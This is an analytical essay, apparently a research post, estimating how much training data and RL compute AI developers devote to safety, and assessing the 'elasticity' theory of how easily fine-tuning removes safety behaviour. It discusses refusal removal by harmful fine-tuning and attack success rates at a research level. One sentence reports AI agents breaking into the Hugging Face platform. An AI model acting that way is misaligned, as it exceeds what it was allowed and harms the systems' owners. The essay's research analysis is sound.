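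By contrast, the share of safety examples rose in NVIDIA's main models. In 2025 the company released the training data for an earlier family of reasoning models, Llama-Nemotron, in which 31,426 of about 33 million examples (0.095%) were for safety. The share for Super was about 0.6%. The number of safety examples grew by less than half, but the total shrank by nearly 80%, so the share rose almost sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because a released dataset can differ from the mixture that a developer trains on.

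Growth in agent data didn't prevent this increase. Super had 279,116 conversations about using tools in customer service and similar settings, up from 15,588 for Nano, yet its total number of SFT samples was less than half of Nano's. NVIDIA also used two safety environments in Super's main RL stage, up from none in Nano's. The share can still be tiny when a team concentrates on reasoning, as in Cascade 2, but that is a specialized model, not Super's successor.

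Across both developers, the number of safety examples varied much less than the total number of examples. Apart from Cascade 2, the known safety sets since Tülu 3 contain about 31,000 to 135,000 examples, while the totals range from under 1 million to 33 million. A low safety share is often due more to added math and code than to omitted safety data.

If the safety share of SFT examples determines how firmly a model refuses, Tülu 3's refusals should be harder to remove than Olmo 3's, whereas the two should be nearly equal if the number of safety examples determines it. A direct comparison can't settle this because their base models and training methods differ too much. Nano and Cascade 2 would make a better pair, since they share a base model and some safety data, although their RL stages differ.

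### What developers don't publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many SFT examples they use to train their leading models, how many of those examples concern safety, or what fraction of their RL prompts concern safety. Their system cards describe safety tests in detail but only outline the training data. Anthropic has given the sizes of some experimental datasets but no total for post-training, so their share can't be calculated.

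Developers that release a model's weights don't always release these numbers. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) and the documentation for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models all describe post-training at length without giving the number of safety examples. DeepSeek is a partial exception. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report using 106,000 labeled prompts to train a safety reward model, but they don't say how many of their roughly 800,000 SFT examples were for safety.

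The known shares come from a handful of unusually open developers and don't cover the models most people use. Leading companies face more attacks and public scrutiny than the Allen Institute does, so they may well spend a larger share on safety. They also run much more RL on coding and agent tasks, which would lower the share.

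## How much compute goes to post-training, and how much of that is safety

RL once used negligible compute compared with pretraining, but in some recent models it uses as much or more. Most of the growth that developers have described went to math, code and agent tasks. Few developers publish enough information to estimate safety's share of RL compute. For those that do, the share is probably a few percent at most and may be well under 1%.

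### RL catches up with pretraining

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI then introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total training compute of such early models at about 1.01 times that of the base model alone. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for its next reasoning model, o3. If o1's RL added 1% to the base model's compute, o3's would have added 10%. These percentages are illustrative, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts.

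In another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated RL compute for three reasoning models whose developers had published some details:

- Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for only 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 responses per problem. At 10,000 tokens per response, that is about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute.
- NVIDIA used 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, or roughly 10²³ FLOP. This was under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model that NVIDIA started from.
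- DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by Epoch's estimate, or 20% of the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3.

The two smallest figures are weak evidence about leading models, since Microsoft and NVIDIA first fine-tuned on reasoning examples that other companies' models had written. Epoch expected RL compute to grow quickly. If developers kept increasing it tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only about as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year at the time of Epoch's analysis.

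The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute can also rise because pretraining shrinks. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model. In Epoch's example, a developer who spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training methods could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on newer methods. Post-training rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining, although the developer spends no more on it. Safety training, measured as a share of pretraining, would also rise tenfold even if the developer added no safety examples.

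By July 2025, at least one model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The Information reported that xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, and Ord reads a chart in the launch video as showing that Grok 4's RL compute was about equal to its pretraining compute. If the two models used similar amounts of pretraining compute, Grok 3's RL compute was about a tenth of that amount. In December 2025, DeepSeek put the post-training budget of DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model for Composer 1.5 and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining that base.

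| Model | RL or post-training relative to pretraining | Measured in | Basis |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% | GPU-hours | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Unit not given | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
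| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Cost | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Unit not given | Cursor, via Digital Applied |

The largest companies don't publish this ratio for their main models. In December 2026 Anthropic released its record of pretraining loss over time, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on RL. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. This indirectly shows how much later training can add, but not how much compute the RL used.

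Estimates for whole companies show a larger shift toward post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divided their combined compute from early 2024 to late 2026. Pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the totals appear to cover everything the companies do, including serving customers. These shares can't be converted into a ratio for any one model, because one base model can support many RL runs, including failed ones. Still, they suggest that post-training compute has already reached the parity with pretraining that Epoch projected, and passed it.

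### Why GPU time and FLOP disagree

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice in the table because its developer disclosed GPU time after Epoch had estimated FLOP. DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1: 101,000 for R1-Zero (an experimental model trained with RL alone, which helped produce data for R1), 5,000 for creating SFT data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.79 million GPU-hours. The whole R1 project used 5.3% as much GPU time as the base model, and R1's final training used 1.5% as much.

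These figures also show that Epoch's estimate was too high. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 147,000 chip-hours, less than Epoch's 6 × 10²³. Using 8-bit arithmetic might have raised that limit somewhat, but no training run comes close to peak speed. At 30% of peak, which Epoch assumed for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, R1 would have used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of V3's pretraining compute.

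RL may run at less than 30% of the chips' peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining runs at 15–35% of peak speed and RL at only 5–20%, and their appendix gives an even lower range for RL. RL is slower because it consists largely of generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does. Under the 5–20% assumption, R1's training used 1–3.5% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining, compared with 5.3% as much GPU time, which is what a developer renting chips pays for.

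Counting days is even more misleading. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, took its developers about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. About 47 days went to pretraining, mid-training and training on long documents, and about 9 to post-training. Post-training took about 16% of the days but a much smaller share of the compute that produced the model.

During SFT, the developers ran four training runs in parallel to compare learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and kept one. The final RL run took about five days, including at least a day lost to technical problems. If it used 224 GPUs, as it did when the developers later extended it, then the SFT run they kept and the RL run together took about 1,500 GPU-days, or 3% of the 48,000 used for the earlier stages. Preference tuning would add a little. The developers spent the rest of the nine days on discarded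 runs, evaluation and waiting, or had much of the cluster free for other work.

The Allen Institute for AI continued the RL run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. This raised RL compute considerably, to about 5,800 GPU-days, equal to 12% of the GPU time for the earlier stages. The ratio would be lower in FLOP, for the same reason as with R1.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a larger reasoning model in enough detail to estimate how long RL would have to run to match pretraining compute. Microsoft pretrained the model on 8,192 GPUs. It reports 51 hours of overhead, about 10% of the run, so pretraining must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, and used 4.2 million GPU-hours. The largest RL job ran on 4,864 GPUs of a different generation, with 4,096 generating responses and 768 doing the training. If we treat the two generations as equal, that job would have to run for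 about 36 days to match pretraining in GPU-hours. If it used its chips half as efficiently, it would need about 72 days to match pretraining in FLOP. Microsoft doesn't say how long its RL runs lasted, so the actual ratio of RL to pretraining compute is unknown.

The FLOP formula can also overstate the compute for RL on agent tasks. A coding agent takes hundreds of turns, and each turn adds to the text that the model must read. Microsoft stores the results of earlier processing, and in its main RL runs the model reused them for 97–98% of the text. Counting every token as newly processed at every turn would overstate the total many times over.

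### The best split between pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues, whose chess models also illustrated how reasoning dilutes the loss on an answer, have the most direct evidence on how much RL is worth doing. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, and then used RL on puzzles with a known solution. A puzzle earned a reward of 1 if the model got every move right and 0 otherwise. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues found that one formula predicted the results well:

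puzzle score ≈ f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, C is the compute used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the expected score at C₀, and this score is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The slope g is the number of points gained each time RL compute increases tenfold, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A model with more pretraining therefore scores higher at a given amount of RL and improves faster as RL continues.

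A fixed compute budget is best split between pretraining and RL when moving compute in either direction would no longer raise the score. Pretraining and RL both have diminishing returns. For RL the returns are logarithmic, so going from 1 unit of compute to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100.

For small budgets, that point comes at a low RL share, because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and so has few successes to learn from. The best share rises with the budget, and in the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model it went from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% of total compute at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. In those two cases, RL compute equals about 25% and 39% of pretraining compute.

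If the trend continued, the best split for a leading model could well be half RL or more, as in Grok 4. But that is a very long extrapolation, because the formula only covers budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP, and Ord puts the pretraining of large models at around 10²⁵. Shen and colleagues also checked their findings on a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math. Pretraining loss again predicted the score after RL, and models with more pretraining improved faster, but the researchers did not use that experiment to find the best split.

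The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on how success is measured. RL reliably improved the model's first attempt. But when the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and only one had to succeed, RL added little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The researchers also measured compute in FLOP rather than GPU time. Since a FLOP of RL takes more GPU time than a FLOP of pretraining, a developer with a fixed number of chips would want somewhat less RL than the formula implies.

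We can't tell from this how much RL should go to safety, because the formula describes returns on solving puzzles. A developer who followed it would increase RL to improve performance on the rewarded tasks. Safety training would grow as well only if the developer included safety prompts in the added RL.

### How much a model can learn per FLOP

Compute may be a poor guide to how strongly RL shapes a model. Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model far less information per FLOP than pretraining does.

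In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then learns which token was correct. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. In practice the limit is lower, because much of the text is predictable. Ord estimates it at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In RL on a task with a pass-or-fail result, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives that result, which carries at most 1 bit of information. For a response of 10,000 tokens, this is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent task that takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

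Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 33.55 trillion tokens before RL, or about 100 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. At 8N FLOP per token, RL would need about 25 trillion tokens to use the same amount of compute. If responses averaged 25,000 tokens, that would be a billion responses and at most a billion bits. RL would then account for half of the compute and at most about 0.001% of the information.

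This matters for the claim that safety training is shallow because there is too little of it. If a model learns a behavior more firmly the more information it receives about it, even an enormous RL run might hardly change the balance with pretraining. But Ord calls these figures upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available to it. Some information is also more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment adds bits but little of value, while the success or failure of an attempt is nearly always relevant to the task.

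The argument also does not apply to some newer methods. A reward with several levels can carry more than 1 bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few bits. Distillation from specialist teachers provides much more information, because the teacher gives a target for every token. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models among those now trained this way. Much of what the specialists learned through RL then reaches the final model through a signal as dense as pretraining's.

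Safety RL yields more information per token than RL on long tasks because its responses are shorter. A jailbreak that works half the time yields 1 bit from a response of perhaps 500 tokens, or 20 times as much per token as a 10,000-token math solution. This advantage mostly disappears once the model refuses reliably. At a 99% refusal rate, the average result carries 0.08 bits, which is why developers look for attacks that still succeed.

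Epoch has not answered Ord's information argument, but it has answered his related argument that RL compute brings poor returns. Ord compared two charts of mathematics competition scores from OpenAI's o1 announcement. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

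Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read these slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a study in which a better RL method improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so later runs probably got more from each FLOP. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10,000, but the limit of 1 bit per pass-or-fail result still holds, because a better method can only make fuller use of that bit.

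### How much of the RL is for safety

A larger RL share does not imply a larger safety share. Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute, and s be safety's fraction of RL compute. If we count only pretraining and RL, safety RL makes up rs / (1 + r) of training compute.

Growth in RL can raise or lower safety's share of training compute, depending on what the added RL is for. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and 1% of that RL is for safety, so safety RL is about 0.01% of all training. The developer then increases RL until it equals pretraining. If safety remains 1% of RL, its share of all training rises about 50-fold, to 0.5%. If the developer adds only coding and math, the amount of safety RL stays the same while total compute doubles, so safety's share falls by about half, to 0.005%.

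Olmo 3.1 extended RL by 21 days without adding any deliberate safety training. The extension raised RL from roughly 2% to 12% of the earlier GPU time, but it repeated the prompts used for Olmo 3, which had no safety category. NVIDIA, by contrast, added safety environments to the main RL stage for Nemotron 3 Super.

Turning numbers of prompts into compute requires the length of the responses, which developers rarely publish by category. Microsoft comes closest. It trained three specialist models with RL, one for science and math, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then used their responses as SFT data for a single model. Microsoft AI reports how much each kind of data contributed:

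| Data | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Science, math and competitive coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agent tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The helpfulness and safety samples were a third of the total but only 2% of the tokens, so the other samples were on average 24 times as long. Safety alone accounted for at most 2% of the tokens, since the category also covers following instructions, honesty and writing style.

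The same correction can be roughly applied to the NVIDIA models. Two of Nemotron 3 Super's 21 RL environments (9.5%) were for safety. If every environment supplied the same number of responses, safety would get 9.5% of the tokens if all responses were equally long, and 0.4% if the other responses were 24 times as long as the safety ones. One of the two environments was meant to reduce over-refusal, so the share would be about half as large under the narrow definition. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, safety prompts were less than 8% of the RL prompts with known counts, so the corrected share is less than 0.4%.

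The gap in length may be even wider in live RL runs. Lambert shows Microsoft's data on a million responses from one day of a more recent run. The median instruction-following task took 2 minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. If a safety prompt takes about as long as an instruction-following one, then in a run with equal numbers of safety and software tasks, about 2% of the response time would go to safety. Some of the extra time on software tasks goes to running tools, which uses little GPU compute.

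Scoring, however, raises safety's share of compute. A program can check a math answer with almost no compute, but a safety response usually needs another model to judge it. Microsoft's reward model, built from the same base model, processes a whole set of responses at once and repeats this with each response placed first. With a set of four, it therefore processes every response four times. At 2N FLOP per token each time, the total is 8N, as much as generating the response and training on it. Separate judges also check whether the response follows policy, whether it refuses the right amount and whether its tone is suitable. Safety's share of compute could therefore easily be twice its share of tokens.

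The share of compute also doesn't measure how much priority safety gets in the reward. Microsoft gives any response that breaks its safety policy the lowest possible reward, however good it is otherwise. It adopted this rule because, without it, its reward model gave 88% of such responses a score of at least 3 out of 5. The rule adds almost no compute beyond running the safety judge, yet it can reverse what the model learns from a response. Microsoft also ended training with a short RL stage aimed at safety, over-refusal and style, so safety was prominent at the end despite its tiny share of the tokens.

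For most leading models, it isn't possible to estimate how much post-training compute goes to safety. xAI and Cursor disclosed how much RL they did but not what it was for, although Cursor was training a coding agent. Kaplan says Anthropic uses RL to teach models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things, but doesn't say how much goes to each.

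Some of the compute that companies use for safety during RL goes to monitoring models rather than training them. OpenAI began monitoring its models' reasoning more closely after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. According to Lambert, OpenAI put the overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A company could therefore truthfully report using a lot of compute for safety during RL even if none of the rewards concerned safety.

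### Final training runs and research compute

These ratios describe the training behind a finished model, which is a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they made up 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

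MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost was for a single video model. Without its video models, it falls to about 12%. The comparison is also in dollars, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Claims about how much companies invest in safety usually concern this wider budget. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposed that companies report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic's final runs took about a tenth of that compute, as OpenAI's did in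 2024, its safety work used more than half as much compute as its final runs. But much safety work trains no released model, so the 6% doesn't show how much compute went into teaching Claude to refuse harmful requests.

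## Why a model might return to its pretraining behavior

Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity holds that a model tends to return to its pretraining behavior because pretraining used so much more data than later training. But their mathematics doesn't establish that a shortage of safety data makes safety fragile, and much of the evidence fits other explanations equally well.

Elasticity has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model is harder to push away from its original behavior than to push back to it. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a developer has aligned a model (through any fine-tuning toward wanted behavior, including safety training), the faster it returns to its original behavior when later training pushes the opposite way. Other researchers now cite elasticity as an explanation for shallow alignment, and *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, presents it as the underlying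 theory.

### Prediction as compression

The theory starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding stores a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Adding up these bit counts over a text gives the model's loss on that text, so training that lowers the loss also shrinks the compressed file. The compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length, measures how well a model fits a dataset.

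Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible continuations, each with a probability. They cut the tree off at a depth that increases with model size. They assume that a model trained on several datasets learns the average of their trees, weighted by the size of each dataset.

The paper then defines a normalized compression rate as log M − γ, where γ is the ordinary compression rate and M is the number of continuations at the cutoff. Log M is the space needed to store a continuation if all of them were equally likely, so the difference is the space the model saves compared with blind guessing. By this formula a higher value means a better fit, although the paper describes lower values as better.

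### The theorem and the springs

The main result, Theorem 3.2, concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a much smaller one D₃ (some later fine-tuning). Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. As l grows from zero:

rate of change in fit to D₂ ≈ constant × k × rate of change in fit to D₁

Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as a worsening. On that reading, later fine-tuning damages what the model learned from the alignment data about k times as fast as it damages what the model learned from pretraining.

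They compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on each, and the less stiff spring stretches more. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness and change in fit corresponds to stretch, so size multiplied by change in fit is the same for both datasets.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 6 trillion tokens and aligns it on 600 million, so k is 10,000. Someone then fine-tunes it on another 600,000 tokens. According to the formulas in the proof, the fit to the alignment data changes in proportion to l/k and the fit to the pretraining data in proportion to l/k². The table compares these changes with those in a model that had ten times as much alignment data. It omits constants that don't depend on the amounts of data.

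| | 600 million alignment tokens | 6 billion alignment tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| k | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| l | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Change in fit to alignment data (l/k) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Change in fit to pretraining data (l/k²) | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ratio of the two changes | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Ten times as much alignment data cuts the ratio to a tenth, but only because the fit to the pretraining data changes ten times as much. The fit to the alignment data changes by the same amount with either amount of data. The spring analogy hides this because it suggests that the force stays the same, whereas in the formulas the force also grows tenfold. So even if the theorem is right, it doesn't imply that a larger safety share would protect safe behavior, unless the alignment data approached the size of the pretraining data.

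### Whether the theorem applies to real training

The most serious problem is that the theorem assumes the model is fitted to all three datasets at once. Real training is sequential, and the order matters a great deal.

Suppose refusals follow a certain harmful request 1% of the time in the pretraining data and 99% of the time in the alignment data, and the request is equally common in both. A model fitted to a mixture with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data (k = 10,000) would refuse about 1.01% of the time. Ten times as much alignment data would raise that to about 1.1%. But the safety-trained Llama-2-7B chat model gave no harmful answers in the 2024 tests, because its safety training came last and could override earlier training.

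The mixture also can't explain why safety is easy to remove. Adding 600,000 tokens to 6 trillion lowers the probability of any existing continuation by at most one part in ten million. In practice, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. To explain either result, we have to consider the order of training as well as the amount of data.

The theorem also assumes that the three datasets are unrelated. Harmful fine-tuning data contradict the safety data and resemble some of the pretraining text, and these relationships affect which fit gets worse. A model fitted jointly to the first two datasets minimizes k × L₁ + L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are its average losses on the pretraining and safety data. At this minimum, a small change to the model leaves the sum almost unchanged, so if L₂ rises a little, L₁ must fall by about 1/k of that amount.

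The factor of k is sound, but the paper's claim that both fits get worse can't be right. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because it uses an approximation that drops a term slightly larger than the final result. Without that approximation, unrelated new data would worsen the fit to the pretraining data and slightly improve the fit to the alignment data. New data that contradict the alignment data, which is the case that matters for safety, would do the opposite.

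The remaining assumption is that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so that a few continuations are very common and many are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. It is doubtful for safety data, where the same few refusal phrases may recur constantly. As printed, the proof gives a ratio of k/α² rather than k, where α describes how quickly the rare continuations thin out. If α were 10, the ratio for the first model in the table would be 100 instead of 10,000. But the argument from the minimum gives exactly k for any distribution, so the theory depends less on this assumption than it appears to.

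### Testing resistance

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered a set of new prompts, and the researchers trained the copies on one another's answers. Training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers continues the original fine-tuning, so they call it forward alignment. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers is inverse alignment. They took a lower training loss to mean that a direction was easier. These are the losses for the models fine-tuned on safety data, with the inverse direction first:

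| Model | Copies 1 and 2 | Copies 2 and 3 | Copies 1 and 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | 0.2730 / 0.2809 | 0.2654 / 0.2691 | 0.2845 / 0.2883 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.2419 / 0.2439 | 0.2320 / 0.2327 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2097 / 0.2156 | 0.2008 / 0.2427 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

The inverse loss is lower in all nine safety comparisons, by 0.3% to 17%. It is also lower in all 18 comparisons on two other datasets, one of general instructions and one of questions that test truthfulness.

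The pattern is consistent, but the two directions use different answers as targets. If an earlier copy's answers are easier to predict, perhaps because they are less varied, the inverse loss will be lower even if neither direction is easier to learn. The experiment also doesn't vary the amount of pretraining, so it can't show that the amount of data causes the difference.

### More safe data, and less safety at the end

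The rebound experiment is more directly relevant to whether more safety data would help. Ji and colleagues trained copies of Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe responses from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They then trained each copy on 100 to 2,000 unsafe responses from the same dataset and used a separate model to score the safety of the copy's answers.

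The copies with more safe data started out safer, became unsafe faster and finished less safe. Most of the drop in safety came early, and then safety leveled off. The same happened when the researchers replaced safe and unsafe answers with positive and negative film reviews. They attribute the early drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretraining behavior, and the leveling off to resistance, because the model has nearly returned to that behavior.

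The safer copies started higher, so it makes sense that they fell faster, but it is surprising that they also finished lower. In the spring analogy, a copy with ten times as much safe data has a spring ten times as stiff, which should stretch less under the same pull.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends elasticity to individual training examples, describes a way to reconcile the two. A more deeply aligned model is further from its pretrained state, so the force pulling it back is stronger. That would explain why it falls faster but not why it ends lower, because a stronger pull toward the pretrained state doesn't change where that state is.

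The extra safe examples may have taught the models the dataset's style of conversation as well as safety. The unsafe responses came from the same dataset, so knowing the style may have made the models pick them up more readily. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the models finished lower because of how the experiment was set up, not because of a general rule.

The result counts against the idea that more data would fix the problem. But the models are small and old, and other studies that vary the number of safety examples have found different results.

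### Later replications

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on safe responses and then on unsafe ones, drawing 8,192 examples for each stage. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level no matter how long the first stage had lasted. It didn't end below that level, as it had in the earlier experiment, so that earlier result looks less general.

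Bad behavior was just as easy to reverse. Models that had learned to give harmful advice mostly stopped after a few steps of training on good advice. Ji and colleagues had found the same symmetry when they trained on negative film reviews first and positive ones second. The symmetry fits a pull toward pretraining behavior, since pretraining produced neither extreme. It also fits the simpler explanation that a small amount of fine-tuning is easy to override with more fine-tuning, whether the good or the bad training comes first.

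Harmless data make a better test, because they don't teach the opposite behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports aligning a Llama 3.1 model with direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning, until its attack success rate was 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset raised the rate to 66.96%, and with 5,000 examples it was 67.88%. This sharp fall in safety followed by a plateau fits the prediction of elasticity, provided that the plateau is close to the base model's own rate.

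Huang and colleagues also saw safety decline when the second stage used Alpaca. But they had trained their models on Alpaca before the safety stage to teach them to follow instructions, so the decline may have been a return to that recent training rather than to pretraining.

### What remains after the behavior returns

A model can return to its old behavior without returning to its old state. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level and measured how well they still predicted the safe responses from the first stage, which is nearly the same measure of fit that the elasticity theory uses. In one set of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 (a probability of about 25%) before any safety training. After safety training and its reversal, it was −1.152 (about 32%) for the model given 128 steps of safety training and −1.041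 (about 35%) for the one given 1,024.

The models with more safety training also became safe again faster when the researchers repeated that training. The longer training had left a lasting effect that wouldn't show up in a test of harmful requests. Elasticity doesn't rule this out, but a pull toward pretraining can't explain it. Harmful training can leave a lasting effect too, and a model that has apparently recovered from it can relapse after very little more.

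Huang and colleagues explain rebound without referring to the amount of pretraining data. They derive a formula for how the probability of a safe answer changes during SFT. One part depends on the new training data. The other, which they call the rebound force, depends on the answers the model currently gives. For an answer of a single token, and ignoring how learning one answer affects others, it is:

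rebound force = −p × (concentration of safe answers) + (1 − p) × (concentration of unsafe answers)

Here p is the probability of a safe answer. Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual answers of that kind, so it is 1 if the model always gives the same one and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. For a model that is safe 95% of the time, the first term is −0.95 if it has one way of refusing and −0.095 if it has ten equally likely ones. The second term is at most 0.05. A model with one stock refusal should therefore lose its safety much more easily than a model with varied refusals.

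To test this, the researchers made four safety datasets from the same prompts. In the narrowest, every response was the same sentence. The next used ten stock refusals, the third used responses written by another model, and the broadest rewrote those responses in ten styles, such as poetic and technical. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower levels of safety. They also lost safety faster than the other models when both started from the same level.

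This suggests that a developer could slow the loss of safety by varying the responses, without adding any prompts. The evidence for the formula is indirect, because the researchers couldn't measure the forces in a real language model. The formula also applies only to SFT on limited data.

### Larger models and longer pretraining

If pretraining data cause the rebound, more pretraining should make it stronger. Ji and colleagues tested this on checkpoints (copies saved during training) of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoints lost their safe behavior faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They found the same pattern with increasing model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded in the film-review test. But the ratio k doesn't depend on model size, so the theorem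 doesn't explain why larger models should rebound more.

The TinyLlama comparison is closer to the theory, but the number of tokens wasn't the only thing that changed between checkpoints. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TinyLlama*, describe training on about 950 billion tokens of text, repeated roughly three times. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ along a cosine curve. The values at each checkpoint follow from that schedule:

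| Tokens processed | Passes through the data | Planned learning rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 trillion | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 trillion | 0.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 1.1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 trillion | 2.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.5 trillion | 2.6 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 trillion | 3.2 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

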